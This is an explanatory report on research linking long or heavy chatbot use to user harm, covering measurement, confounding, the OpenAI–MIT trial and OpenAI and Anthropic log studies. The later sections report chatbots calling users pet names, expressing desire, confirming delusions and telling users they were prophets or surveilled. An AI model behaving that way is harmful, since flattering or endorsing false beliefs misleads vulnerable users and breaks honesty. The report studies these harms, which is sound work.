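# Evidence linking long or heavy chatbot use to user harm

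## What heavy use means and how harm could be traced to it

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Those in wide use today run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to generate more. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant, while Replika and Character.AI offer conversation with an invented character. OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, according to Mills Rodrigo's *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026). Some talk to it for hours, and families have sued over suicides that followed months of conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which signs of emotional dependence rise with use.

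Research on whether use causes such harm is new. Of the 51 peer-reviewed papers on chatbot engagement and dependence that Yan (2026) gathered in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, 45 were published in 2024 or later. This research has two recurring difficulties: "heavy use" refers to several different quantities, and people choose how much they talk to a chatbot, often for reasons related to their health.

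### Four measures of use

Session length is how long one continuous conversation lasts, in minutes or messages. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), the sessions of 36 American undergraduates between December 2022 and January 2024 lasted 13.2 minutes on average.

Daily amount is the total number of minutes or messages across all sessions in a day. Researchers have to estimate the minutes for typed chats. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) counted the actual time between two messages if it was under a minute, and counted 15 seconds if it was longer. They checked this rule against voice recordings and found that it tends to underestimate the time. They still preferred minutes to messages, because a person typing may put into one message what a person speaking spreads over five.

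Frequency is how often someone opens the chatbot. In a September 2026 survey of 500 online research participants, 32.2% reported using ChatGPT at least daily (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). In chat histories from a separate group of established users, the median was about one conversation every four days.

Tenure is the number of months or years since a person started.

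A user can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. A translator who has used ChatGPT for five minutes every working day since 2023 has high frequency and long tenure, but short sessions. Someone who started using Character.AI three weeks ago and talks to it all night on Saturdays has long sessions, but low frequency and short tenure. The measures also fit different ideas of how harm might arise. Session length matters if a chatbot's replies get worse as a conversation grows, daily amount of use matters if it displaces sleep or time with friends, and tenure matters if attachment builds slowly.

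Heavy use, meaning a high total over days or weeks, has no agreed threshold. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heaviest user in the OpenAI–MIT trial of 981 ChatGPT users averaged under 28 minutes a day. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises 36 cases from the press in which intense use meant daily conversation, sometimes for several hours. Results for the trial's heaviest-using tenth may not apply to people like these. The unit of time also matters, because researchers often report a coefficient (β), the change in an outcome that a statistical model associates with a one-unit change in a predictor, and a β of 0.03 per minute is sixty times as steep as 0.03 per hour.

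### Common harms and rare ones

Surveys and trials are well suited to measuring loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence, problematic use, and symptoms of depression or anxiety. Every participant gets a questionnaire score, so a few hundred people can be enough to show a difference. Emotional dependence here means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. Problematic use means use that a person cannot control and that interferes with the rest of their life.

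Using a chatbot a lot is not the same as being dependent on or addicted to it. Yan reserves "dependence" for cases with impaired control or damage to daily functioning. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Linking time spent to problematic use can also be circular, because if a scale for problematic use includes items about excessive use, its scores will rise with time spent almost by definition.

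Delusions, mania and suicide are far rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. These figures count signs in text, not diagnoses, and OpenAI warns that for a condition affecting one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At 0.07%, researchers would expect a trial of 1,000 people to include fewer than one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. They would need about 34,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance level.

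Nobody has run a trial of that size for this purpose, so knowledge of the gravest harms comes from company logs, patient records and individual cases. Documented cases are few even in a psychiatric population. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) found chatbot use that worsened psychosis in the notes of 28 of 215,712 patients. The literature is also thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) sorted 119 articles by topic and put 36 under dependence but only 7 under psychosis.

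Some harms fall between the two groups. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) lists compulsive use, broken sleep and withdrawal from other people, all of which can occur even when no message in the transcript is alarming.

### Rival explanations for the link

If heavy users turn out to be worse off, the most familiar explanation other than the use itself is prior vulnerability, such as mental illness, suicidal thoughts, loneliness or a similar risk that existed before the use in question. Vulnerability can act as a confounder, a factor that raises both use and harm, so the two can be correlated without one causing the other.

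In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 200 are vulnerable. Half of the vulnerable users are heavy users, compared with one in eight of the others. Harm affects 10% of the vulnerable users and 1% of the others, regardless of how much they use the chatbot.

| | Heavy users | Lighter users |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 10 harmed out of 100 | 10 harmed out of 100 |
| Not vulnerable | 1 harmed out of 100 | 7 harmed out of 700 |
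| Everyone | 11 out of 200 (5.5%) | 17 out of 800 (2.1%) |

Heavy users suffer harm at more than two and a half times the rate of lighter users, even though use has no effect on harm. The gap exists entirely because half of the heavy users are vulnerable, compared with one in eight of the lighter users.

A researcher who knew which users were vulnerable could compare heavy and lighter users within each row, and the gap would disappear. But questionnaires miss some vulnerable people. If a questionnaire identified only half of the vulnerable users in each column, those it classed as not vulnerable would still show 4.0% harm among heavy users and 1.6% among lighter ones. A gap that remains "after adjusting for mental health" could therefore still come from vulnerability that the questionnaire missed.

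In reverse causation, distress leads to heavier use. Even a bad month can have this effect on someone with no lasting vulnerability. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) describes a survey of Americans aged 18 to 24 in which those who had asked a chatbot for help with their mental health were more likely to test positive for depression or anxiety. People with symptoms have more reason to ask for help, so this pattern would appear even if the chatbot had no effect. Causation can also run in both directions, as when loneliness leads people to use chatbots more and that use makes them lonelier.

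Total minutes of use don't distinguish an hour spent debugging code from an hour of companionship use, meaning use for company or emotional support. If people seeking comfort also talk longer, the total will partly reflect why they use the chatbot. Phang and colleagues found that voice conversations on the open ChatGPT platform contained more emotional cues than typed ones, but they found no clear difference when they assigned people to voice or text. This suggests that people who wanted emotional conversation had been choosing voice. Purpose can also change over time. Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, a support group that collects accounts of delusional episodes, told Mills Rodrigo that of the conversations the group has gathered that ended in delusion or psychosis, only about 5% began with someone seeking therapy.

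Brisson qualified that figure by noting that people send their stories to the project because something went wrong. This kind of selection distorts any collection that starts from harm. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports submitted through the group's website and found that the median length of use was 12 months among the 64 that gave one. They suggest that risk may build over sustained use. Yet around six in ten of the established ChatGPT users in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, who were not selected for harm, had also been using it for more than a year. The samples differ too much for a formal comparison, but a year of use looks ordinary beside this second group.

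Selection also affects studies that ask volunteers for their chat logs. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the Character.AI users who donated their logs were more often single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than those who declined.

The last alternative explanation for a link between long conversations and harm is the way researchers count. They often run a classifier, a program that labels text, on each message and flag the whole conversation if any message is flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100, independently each time, a 10-message conversation has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one false flag, and a 100-message conversation has a 63% chance. With error rate *p* and *n* messages, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 100% as *n* grows. The same is true of correct flags. If distress appears at a constant rate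 per message, longer conversations are more likely to contain it, even though their messages are no more distressing on average.

Phang and colleagues corrected for conversation length by calculating the probability that a fixed number of messages, drawn at random from the conversation, would include at least one flagged message. If *m* of *N* messages are flagged and *K* are drawn, the score is 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*)/C(*N*, *K*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Heavier users still scored higher after the correction, though the heaviest users' scores fell relative to the rest, so length explained only part of the pattern.

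### What each kind of study can rule out

A one-time survey measures use and harm at the same time, so it cannot settle which came first. It can rule out chance and any confounders that the researchers measured well. Much of the evidence comes from such surveys. Of the 22 empirical papers in Yan's review, 16 offered weak support for any claim about direction, 6 offered moderate support, and none could support a firm causal model.

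Studies that follow the same people over months can show whether heavy use came before the harm. If heavy use in January predicts loneliness in June among people who were equally lonely in January, their earlier loneliness cannot explain the difference. A divorce in March could still explain it, since it may raise both use and loneliness between the two measurements. Follow-up studies without a comparison group are also prone to regression to the mean, because people who join at their loneliest tend to be less lonely later, whatever they do in between.

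Trials reduce confounding by assigning people to groups at random, which gives each group about the same mix of vulnerable and robust people, including kinds of vulnerability that nobody measured. This protects only comparisons between the assigned conditions. In the trial of 981 ChatGPT users, Fang and colleagues assigned voice or text and the topic of conversation, but participants decided for themselves how far to go beyond five minutes a day. The comparison of voice with text is therefore experimental, while the comparison of long with short use is a follow-up study within the trial and does not rule out the rival explanations above.

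To test the effect of the amount of use, researchers have to randomise it. If a coin toss assigned each of the 1,000 imaginary users to heavy or light use, each arm would be about 20% vulnerable and would correctly show about 2.8% harm. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came close to this design by assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Such a trial rules out prior vulnerability and reverse causation as explanations for a difference between the arms. However, participants know which arm they are in, which may affect their answers, and the effect of stopping for two weeks may not mirror the effect of two years' use. Ethics boards would also not allow researchers to assign suicidal people to six hours of use a night.

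A case report can describe one person's experience in detail, but it gives almost no evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a low-grade fever, a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia. The messages may have triggered the episode, worsened one that illness or lost sleep had started, or only influenced what the delusions were about. *Characterizing the spiral* finds the same ambiguity across the published cases and concludes that none has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Doctors still usually first notice a rare harm through individual cases, and a transcript can show what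 the chatbot contributed to a delusional spiral, a series of conversations in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together.

### Moderators and mediators

So far, this report has treated vulnerability as an alternative explanation for the harm linked to chatbot use. Vulnerability can also be part of how use causes harm, either as a moderator, which changes the size of the effect, or as a mediator, which is a step through which use leads to harm.

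Reduced contact with other people may mediate the link between heavy use and harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower well-being through reduced human interaction. Showing mediation requires evidence that use changed before contact and contact changed before well-being. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* does not treat emotional dependence as a mediator because its data do not establish this kind of order. Adjusting for a mediator can also hide harm. If heavy use makes people lonely by keeping them at home, a model that holds time with friends constant will remove that harm from its estimate.

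Loneliness may moderate the effect of chatbot use, but it is unclear in which direction. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the association between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among the loneliest people. It also cites work linking intensive companionship use and weak human support to lower well-being. The chatbot's behaviour may also vary with the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that chatbots gave more concerning replies to simulated users with a mental-health vulnerability than to those without one. Vulnerable people may therefore be at greater risk both because of their vulnerability and because chatbots give them worse replies.

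An effect confined to vulnerable people is still an effect. Peanuts kill only people who are allergic to them, but they still cause those deaths, because the person would have lived without the peanut. If the imaginary example is changed so that heavy use doubles the risk for vulnerable people, from 10% to 20%, and leaves everyone else's at 1%, then 10.5% of heavy users are harmed, compared with 2.1% of lighter users. Of that 8.4-point gap, 3.4 points come from who the heavy users are and 5 from what the use did to them. Of the 21 harmed heavy users, 20 were already vulnerable, but ten of those 20 would have been unharmed had they used the chatbot less. Finding that nearly all the victims were vulnerable beforehand would therefore not rule out the chatbot as a cause.

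## The OpenAI–MIT trial of 981 ChatGPT users

Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults in the United States to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and recorded how long each person spent on it. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Both voice groups used ChatGPT's spoken mode, with instructions that made the engaging voice more expressive.

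The researchers also randomised what people talked about. The personal group received a daily prompt, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. The non-personal group received prompts on questions such as whether remote work makes companies more productive. The open-ended group could discuss anything. Crossing three modes with three kinds of conversation gave nine groups of about 109 people each.

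Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes. The loneliness score, from 1 to 4, is the average of eight items, such as how often a person lacks companionship. For socialising, Fang and colleagues used the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, which runs from 0 to 5. Participants reported how many relatives and friends they heard from at least once a month, felt at ease with and could call on for help. Someone who kept the same friends but spent half as many evenings with them could give the same answers, so the scale may miss some of the time with other people that chatbot use replaces.

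The researchers measured emotional dependence by adapting a nine-item questionnaire about dependence on another person, and they measured problematic use with a scale written for ChatGPT. Both scales run from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more dependence or more problematic use.

### The changed result for voice and topic

In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, but that this advantage shrank with heavy use, especially with a neutral voice. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with the MIT team, linked personal conversations to more loneliness but, with moderate use, to less dependence and less problematic use.

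The researchers have since dropped these claims. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effect of any assigned condition on the four outcomes. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the March version already included a mixed model, a regression that allows for several answers from the same person, which showed no significant effect of mode or topic. The advantage for voice came from a different regression, which compared people at equal daily minutes of use.

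Fang and colleagues still report the association with time spent in their revised paper, where participants who "voluntarily used the chatbot more" had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The new abstract gives no coefficients, so the figures below are from the March 2025 version.

### How much worse off the longer users were

Participants who spent more time per day with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the month (a coefficient of 0.03 for daily time), socialised less (−0.05), were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (0.10) and showed more problematic use (0.04).

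These changes are per standard deviation of daily time, a measure of how widely participants' usage varied around the average. Fang and colleagues do not report this standard deviation, but the intervals in their appendix imply that it was about 2.7 minutes. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, so someone one standard deviation above average used it for about eight minutes.

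Someone who used ChatGPT for about 15 minutes a day, ten minutes more than average, was roughly 3.7 standard deviations above the mean (10 ÷ 2.7). Multiplying each coefficient by 3.7 gives the expected difference in points between that person and someone with average use who began the trial with the same score.

| Outcome | Range of scale | β per standard deviation of daily time | Expected difference at ten extra minutes a day |
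|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 0.03 | about +0.11 points |
| Socialising | 0 to 5 | −0.05 | about −0.19 points |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 0.10 | about +0.37 points |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 0.04 | about +0.15 points |

The loneliness score is an average of eight answers, so a difference of 0.11 points amounts to about one step on one question, for example from "rarely" to "sometimes". The difference in dependence is larger, at one step on about three of the nine questions.

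Starting scores predicted final scores far better than time spent using ChatGPT did. A participant who began one point lonelier than another ended about 0.88 points lonelier, given the same amount of use. That is around eight times the difference associated with ten extra minutes of use a day. For dependence, a one-point difference at the start corresponded to a 0.76-point difference at the end. Most of the difference in loneliness between participants after four weeks therefore existed before the trial began.

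A small average difference can result from a large change in a few people. If one user in ten became a full point lonelier and the rest were unaffected, the average would rise by only 0.1 points. The coefficients cannot show whether this happened or everyone became slightly lonelier.

The coefficients may also be less precise than reported. A regression's degrees of freedom should be slightly below the number of independent observations, which here is 981 participants, but this regression has 4,896. That is just under five times 981 (4,905), which suggests that the model counted each person five times. If the five entries carried the same information, the true standard errors would be about 2.2 times as large as the reported ones (the square root of five). A result reported at p = 0.0001 would then have a true p-value of about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The coefficients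 would not change, but the smallest, for loneliness, could more easily be due to chance.

### Who chose to talk for longer

Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so the coefficients for time could have the same alternative explanations as those in an ordinary follow-up study. Adjusting for starting scores accounts at least partly for loneliness before the trial, but not for events during it, such as a breakup in the second week, that could increase both use and loneliness.

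Participants had agreed to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Average use was 5.3 minutes and some people went far above that, so many others must have fallen short. The light users were therefore partly people who skipped the daily task. Some may have skipped it because they were out with friends or busy at work, while people with more free time would have found it easier to comply and to keep talking afterwards. Free time could thus produce an association between longer use and a smaller social network, even if the chatbot did no harm.

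One of the trial's analyses suggests that much of the link between daily use and loneliness arose because certain kinds of people both talked to ChatGPT longer and became lonelier. When Fang and colleagues added participants' characteristics to the model, the coefficient for loneliness fell from 0.03 to 0.01 per standard deviation of daily time and was no longer statistically significant.

This does not quite prove confounding, because some of the characteristics, such as trust in the chatbot, could themselves grow with use. If they do, they are mediators, and adjusting for them would hide part of a real effect. A general tendency to become attached to people is unlikely to result from a few minutes a day with a chatbot, so adjusting for it carries less of this risk.

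OpenAI and the MIT team describe the links with daily use and personal characteristics as correlations, and say the trial's design cannot establish that they are causal.

### Why the voice groups do not settle the matter

The random assignment of voice is a possible way round this problem. The voice groups spent more time with ChatGPT than the text groups because of a random draw, not because they were lonelier. If extra minutes cause dependence, the voice groups should have ended up more dependent.

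Economists call a random push of this kind an instrument. They estimate the effect of one minute by dividing the difference in the outcome between the groups by the difference in minutes. This method works only if the push affects the outcome solely through minutes.

Voice does not meet that condition, because it changes more than the length of the conversation. OpenAI reports that text conversations in the trial contained more emotional cues per message than spoken ones. Fang and colleagues found that both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions. Any of these differences could affect loneliness or dependence directly.

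The method could get the direction of the effect wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that voice adds one minute of use a day, that each extra minute raises dependence by 0.04 points, and that speaking instead of typing lowers dependence by 0.10 points for some unrelated reason. The voice groups would end up 0.06 points less dependent. Dividing by the one extra minute would give an effect of −0.06 points per minute, so longer use would appear to reduce dependence even though it increases it in this example.

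Even without this difficulty, the trial was too small for this test. The coefficient of 0.10 per standard deviation equals a little under 0.04 points of dependence per minute. If participants' final scores typically differed by half a point from what their starting scores predicted, a comparison of about 650 voice users with about 330 text users would need a true difference of nearly 0.1 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A one-minute difference in use would have too small an effect to detect reliably, even if the whole association between minutes and dependence were causal. The lack of a significant difference between voice and text is therefore weak evidence that minutes are harmless.

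In the March analysis, Fang and colleagues instead compared voice with text at equal daily minutes, and voice users did better. Holding minutes constant can create a spurious difference between the modes. Being assigned to voice changed how long people talked, so voice and text users with equal minutes were different kinds of people.

In a hypothetical trial, 200 participants are assigned to text and 200 to voice. Half of each group are prone to dependence and score 2.0 at the end, while the other half score 1.0. Neither voice nor minutes of use affects anyone's score. In the text group, the prone half use the chatbot for ten minutes a day and the others for five. The voice group follows the same pattern, except that 50 of the 100 less prone participants also use it for ten minutes, because speaking is easier than typing.

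| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes a day | 100 prone; average score 2.0 | 100 prone and 50 others; average score 1.67 |
| Five minutes a day | 100 others; average score 1.0 | 50 others; average score 1.0 |
| Everyone | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Among people who use the chatbot for ten minutes, voice users score a third of a point lower on dependence than text users. This is only because the people who type for ten minutes are those prone to dependence, while many of those who speak for ten minutes are not. The last row shows that voice made no difference. Minutes of use are also linked to dependence in this example, although they have no effect on it.

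The trial likewise found no significant difference between the assigned groups but an advantage for voice at equal usage time. Selection could have produced that advantage, but voice might also have helped at a given conversation length while doing harm by making conversations longer, with the two effects cancelling out. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because the trial did not assign usage time. The simple example also does not reproduce how the advantage shrank at high use, though different assumptions about who talks longest in each mode could do so.

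Voice may also cause harm by keeping people talking for longer. Adjusting for minutes of use would remove that harm from the estimate, so it would be the wrong way to find out whether adding a voice to a chatbot is safe. The harm is included when everyone assigned to voice is compared with everyone assigned to text.

### Attachment, trust and earlier use of companion apps

Fang and colleagues also looked at which participants fared worse. Those with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end of the month, after adjusting for their initial loneliness. Participants who trusted the chatbot more showed more dependence on it and more problematic use, as did those who saw it as a friend who could fit into their personal life.

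Participants who had used companion apps before the trial also ended it with more emotional dependence and more problematic use than other participants. The trial measured dependence on ChatGPT, so these participants may have brought with them a habit of treating chatbots as company rather than as tools for tasks.

Women socialised slightly less than men by the end of the trial, and participants assigned a voice of the opposite gender reported more loneliness and dependence.

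In these exploratory analyses, the researchers searched for patterns rather than testing a few predictions fixed in advance. Searches like this turn up some patterns by chance. For instance, testing 20 characteristics against four outcomes would produce about four significant results at the 5% level even if none of the characteristics mattered. The findings on trust and on seeing the chatbot as a friend are more believable because they agree, but the two attitudes overlap, so neither finding separately confirms the other.

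In the trial, people with a stronger tendency towards attachment were lonelier after four weeks than others who had started out equally lonely. OpenAI writes that such people were "more likely to experience negative effects from chatbot use", but they might have become lonelier in any four weeks, with or without ChatGPT. To show that attachment makes a person more susceptible, the researchers needed a group who did not use ChatGPT, so that they could test whether the chatbot itself changed loneliness more in strongly attached people than in others.

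### A month of light use with no one abstaining

The trial had no group that went without ChatGPT, since everyone was told to use it every day. Any change in average loneliness over the month could therefore have come from the season, the news or filling in questionnaires about loneliness. The trial can compare ways of using a chatbot, but it cannot show whether using one for a few minutes a day leaves people better or worse off than not using one. Later experiments compared chatbot users with people assigned to other activities, or had users stop using chatbots.

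Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so the starting score includes any attachment to ChatGPT that formed in the first few days. Because the model adjusted for that score, an effect that appeared quickly and lasted would largely not show up in the results. The 0.76 for starting dependence may therefore partly reflect the first week of use, and the loneliness figure is better evidence of what people were like before the trial.

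The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, or 39%. People who found daily conversations with a chatbot tedious or upsetting may have left the study. If so, those who remained would be people who tolerated the conversations unusually well. Losses can also weaken the randomised comparisons. For example, if the engaging voice irritated people with many friends and the text version did not, the engaging-voice group would lose more of its sociable participants, and the resulting difference between the groups would look like an effect of the voice.

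This trial differs most from the cases that have caused most alarm in the amount of use. No participant averaged more than 27.7 minutes a day. Three hours a day is about 65 standard deviations above the trial's average. If each standard deviation added 0.10 points of dependence, as the trial's linear estimate implies, three hours would add 6.5 points on a scale that spans only four points. The relationship must therefore stop being linear somewhere above the range the trial covered. It could flatten, so that the third hour adds little, or it could steepen at first, for instance once use begins to cut into sleep.

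The trial differed from the severe cases in other ways too. It excluded anyone who reported being under 18. It also lasted only four weeks, and OpenAI and the MIT team acknowledge that meaningful changes in well-being may take longer to appear. Most participants used ChatGPT as the study asked, for about as long as it asked. People who use ChatGPT of their own accord choose when to start, what to talk about and when to stop. The same research collaboration studied their behaviour separately, using ChatGPT's usage logs.

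## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage logs show

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have each searched real conversations for signs of attachment and distress, but they know little about their users' lives outside those conversations.

Phang and colleagues examined more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, starting in late 2024. They studied Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with ChatGPT in real time, because they expected speech to bring out more emotion than typing. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most of the emotional cues they tracked appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. Rates among voice users are therefore much higher than across ChatGPT as a whole.

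The researchers compared power users with a control group of randomly sampled voice users. They classed someone as a power user if, on any day, that person ranked among the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages. They then followed that person's conversations until the study ended. The most detailed analysis covered three months of use by about 6,000 power users, who held more than 80% of their conversations in English.

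### How the classifiers work

Each classifier is a question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five broad questions cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. Twenty narrower ones cover specific cues, such as whether the user seeks emotional support or whether ChatGPT calls the user "honey". To save computing, the researchers ran a narrower question only when the model had answered yes to a related broad one. They instructed the model to ignore fiction that the user was writing.

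No human read the conversations, which protected privacy but meant the researchers had to rely on the model's classifications. They had checked each classifier against only a small set of examples. A positive classification is also not evidence of harm. For example, "Thank you for being here" counts as affectionate language whether the user cannot sleep without ChatGPT or has just rehearsed a difficult phone call.

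### Most heavy users showed little emotion

Power users triggered every classifier more often than controls did, and triggered some of them more than twice as often. Some of the largest gaps were in how often ChatGPT used pet names, made demands on the user and expressed desire. ChatGPT therefore behaved differently with heavy users, though some of these users may have asked it to. Instructions saved in a user's settings do not seem to explain the emotional cues, because power users with and without such instructions had similar rates.

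Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. For most classifiers, most power users triggered them in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. Only the top tenth of users triggered them regularly, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use is more common among heavy users, but heavy use alone is a weak indicator that someone uses ChatGPT for companionship.

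Survey responses differed less. In mid-November 2024, 1,743 power users and 2,333 controls answered a pop-up survey. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group saw ChatGPT as a friend or preferred it to meeting people in person.

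The survey was voluntary and appeared only as a pop-up on the website, so people who used ChatGPT solely on their phones could not answer. Voice mode was at first available only on phones. The survey could over-represent strongly attached users if they were especially keen to answer, or under-represent them if they were too absorbed in a conversation to bother. Among roughly 400 people with both survey answers and mostly English conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations. This suggests that the classifiers' results partly reflect how people see ChatGPT, but it does not show whether that attachment harms them.

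### Choosing people on their heaviest day

One day among the 1,000 heaviest users was enough to make someone a power user for the rest of the study. By the end, the group included at least 6,000 people, so at least five in six were outside the top 1,000 on a typical day late in the study. Only about half had used the voice mode on 14 or more days, partly because people who joined late had less time to do so. Many power users' total use over weeks may therefore not have been high.

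Selecting people this way can also cause regression to the mean. Someone whose relationship has just ended might talk to ChatGPT all night, join the study as a power user and return to asking about recipes two weeks later. Their share of emotional conversations would fall even if ChatGPT had done nothing to help. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that enrolling people after a burst of use may bias their observations.

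For most power users with at least 14 days of use, a straight line fitted to the daily share of conversations containing a given cue was flat or sloped downwards. For a minority, it rose. The downward slopes are weak evidence that heavy use is harmless, because a fading crisis could produce them and could also hide a slow growth in attachment.

Some of the rising lines will be due to chance. Suppose a user has three conversations a day for 14 days, each with a constant 10% chance of containing the cue. For about a third of such users, the fitted line would rise or fall by at least 15 percentage points over that period. The researchers also had no information on events such as bereavement or divorce, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or a change in the user's life caused a real rise.

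### The correction for long conversations

Phang and colleagues correct for conversation length by basing scores on a fixed-size sample of messages, which greatly reduces the weight of isolated flags in long conversations. With a sample of ten, one flagged message gives a score of 1 in a ten-message conversation but 0.1 in a 100-message conversation.

The researchers tested this correction only on conversations from the parallel trial, where they had classified each message separately. For the power users and controls on the open platform, a model processed each conversation in a single pass, and the published scores are not adjusted for length. A single pass avoids a separate chance of error for every message, but some of the gap between power users and controls may still come from longer conversations rather than more emotional ones.

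### False beliefs and vulnerability in Claude conversations

Emotional cues don't reliably reveal delusions, because delusions can develop in a conversation with no affection in it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for false beliefs more directly, in about 1.5 million randomly sampled Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale from none to severe.

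One rating covered the potential for Claude's replies to distort the user's beliefs about reality. A severe rating meant that Claude had, for example, confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received this rating. In some of them, Claude told users that they were prophets or the targets of coordinated surveillance.

The rating measures potential for distortion because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what the user went on to believe. In 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it, and most still held the belief. Sharma and colleagues consider this figure a likely minimum, since people may act on a false belief without returning to mention it. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more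 often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so user ratings would not expose the problem.

About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, more than four times the rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs. These users described bereavement, domestic violence, financial collapse or suicidal thoughts, often several at once. Much of this distress had obvious sources outside the chatbot. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user's support from other people seemed to have collapsed, which could be a reason for relying on a chatbot or a result of it.

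The ratings are imprecise. When a person checked 350 ratings from 50 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5's rating matched theirs exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Errors of one level matter for rare categories. If there were five moderate cases for every severe one, and the model rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, a third of the conversations it rated severe would actually be moderate, even if it missed no severe cases.

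### Why risk rises with vulnerability and attachment

Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distorted beliefs, judgements or actions generally rose with the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude and reliance on it. Signs that distortion had occurred also rose with these factors. Vulnerable people may be more likely to bring a false belief to the conversation, or Claude may be more likely to agree with someone in distress.

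Conversation length could also produce this pattern. Imagine 1,000 short conversations and 1,000 long ones. In the short ones, the user reveals a vulnerability 1% of the time and Claude endorses a false belief 1% of the time, independently of each other. In the long ones, both chances are 10%, still independently. Claude would then endorse a false belief in about 9% of all conversations with a visible vulnerability and about 5% of the others, even though vulnerability has no effect on its replies. The same model also rated both vulnerability and endorsement from the same text, so misreading one could influence its rating of the other.

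Most of the patterns of distorted beliefs that the researchers identified grew worse as the conversation went on. Users sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and users built further claims on the answer. This fits the idea that long sessions are dangerous, but the researchers examined only conversations rated moderate or severe, so those that escalated are probably overrepresented. If a user raised a suspicion and Claude talked them out of it, the conversation would probably have received a lower rating and been excluded.

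About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. At those rates, a person would need at least eight coding conversations to run the same risk as in one about a relationship, so a programmer who works with Claude all day could be at lower risk than someone who asks it about their marriage twice a week.

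### One conversation cannot reveal weeks of use

To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation without linking it to others from the same person. The roughly 1,140 conversations they found with severe potential for distorted beliefs could therefore have come from 1,140 people or from 114 people with ten each. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities, which have very different implications for heavy use.

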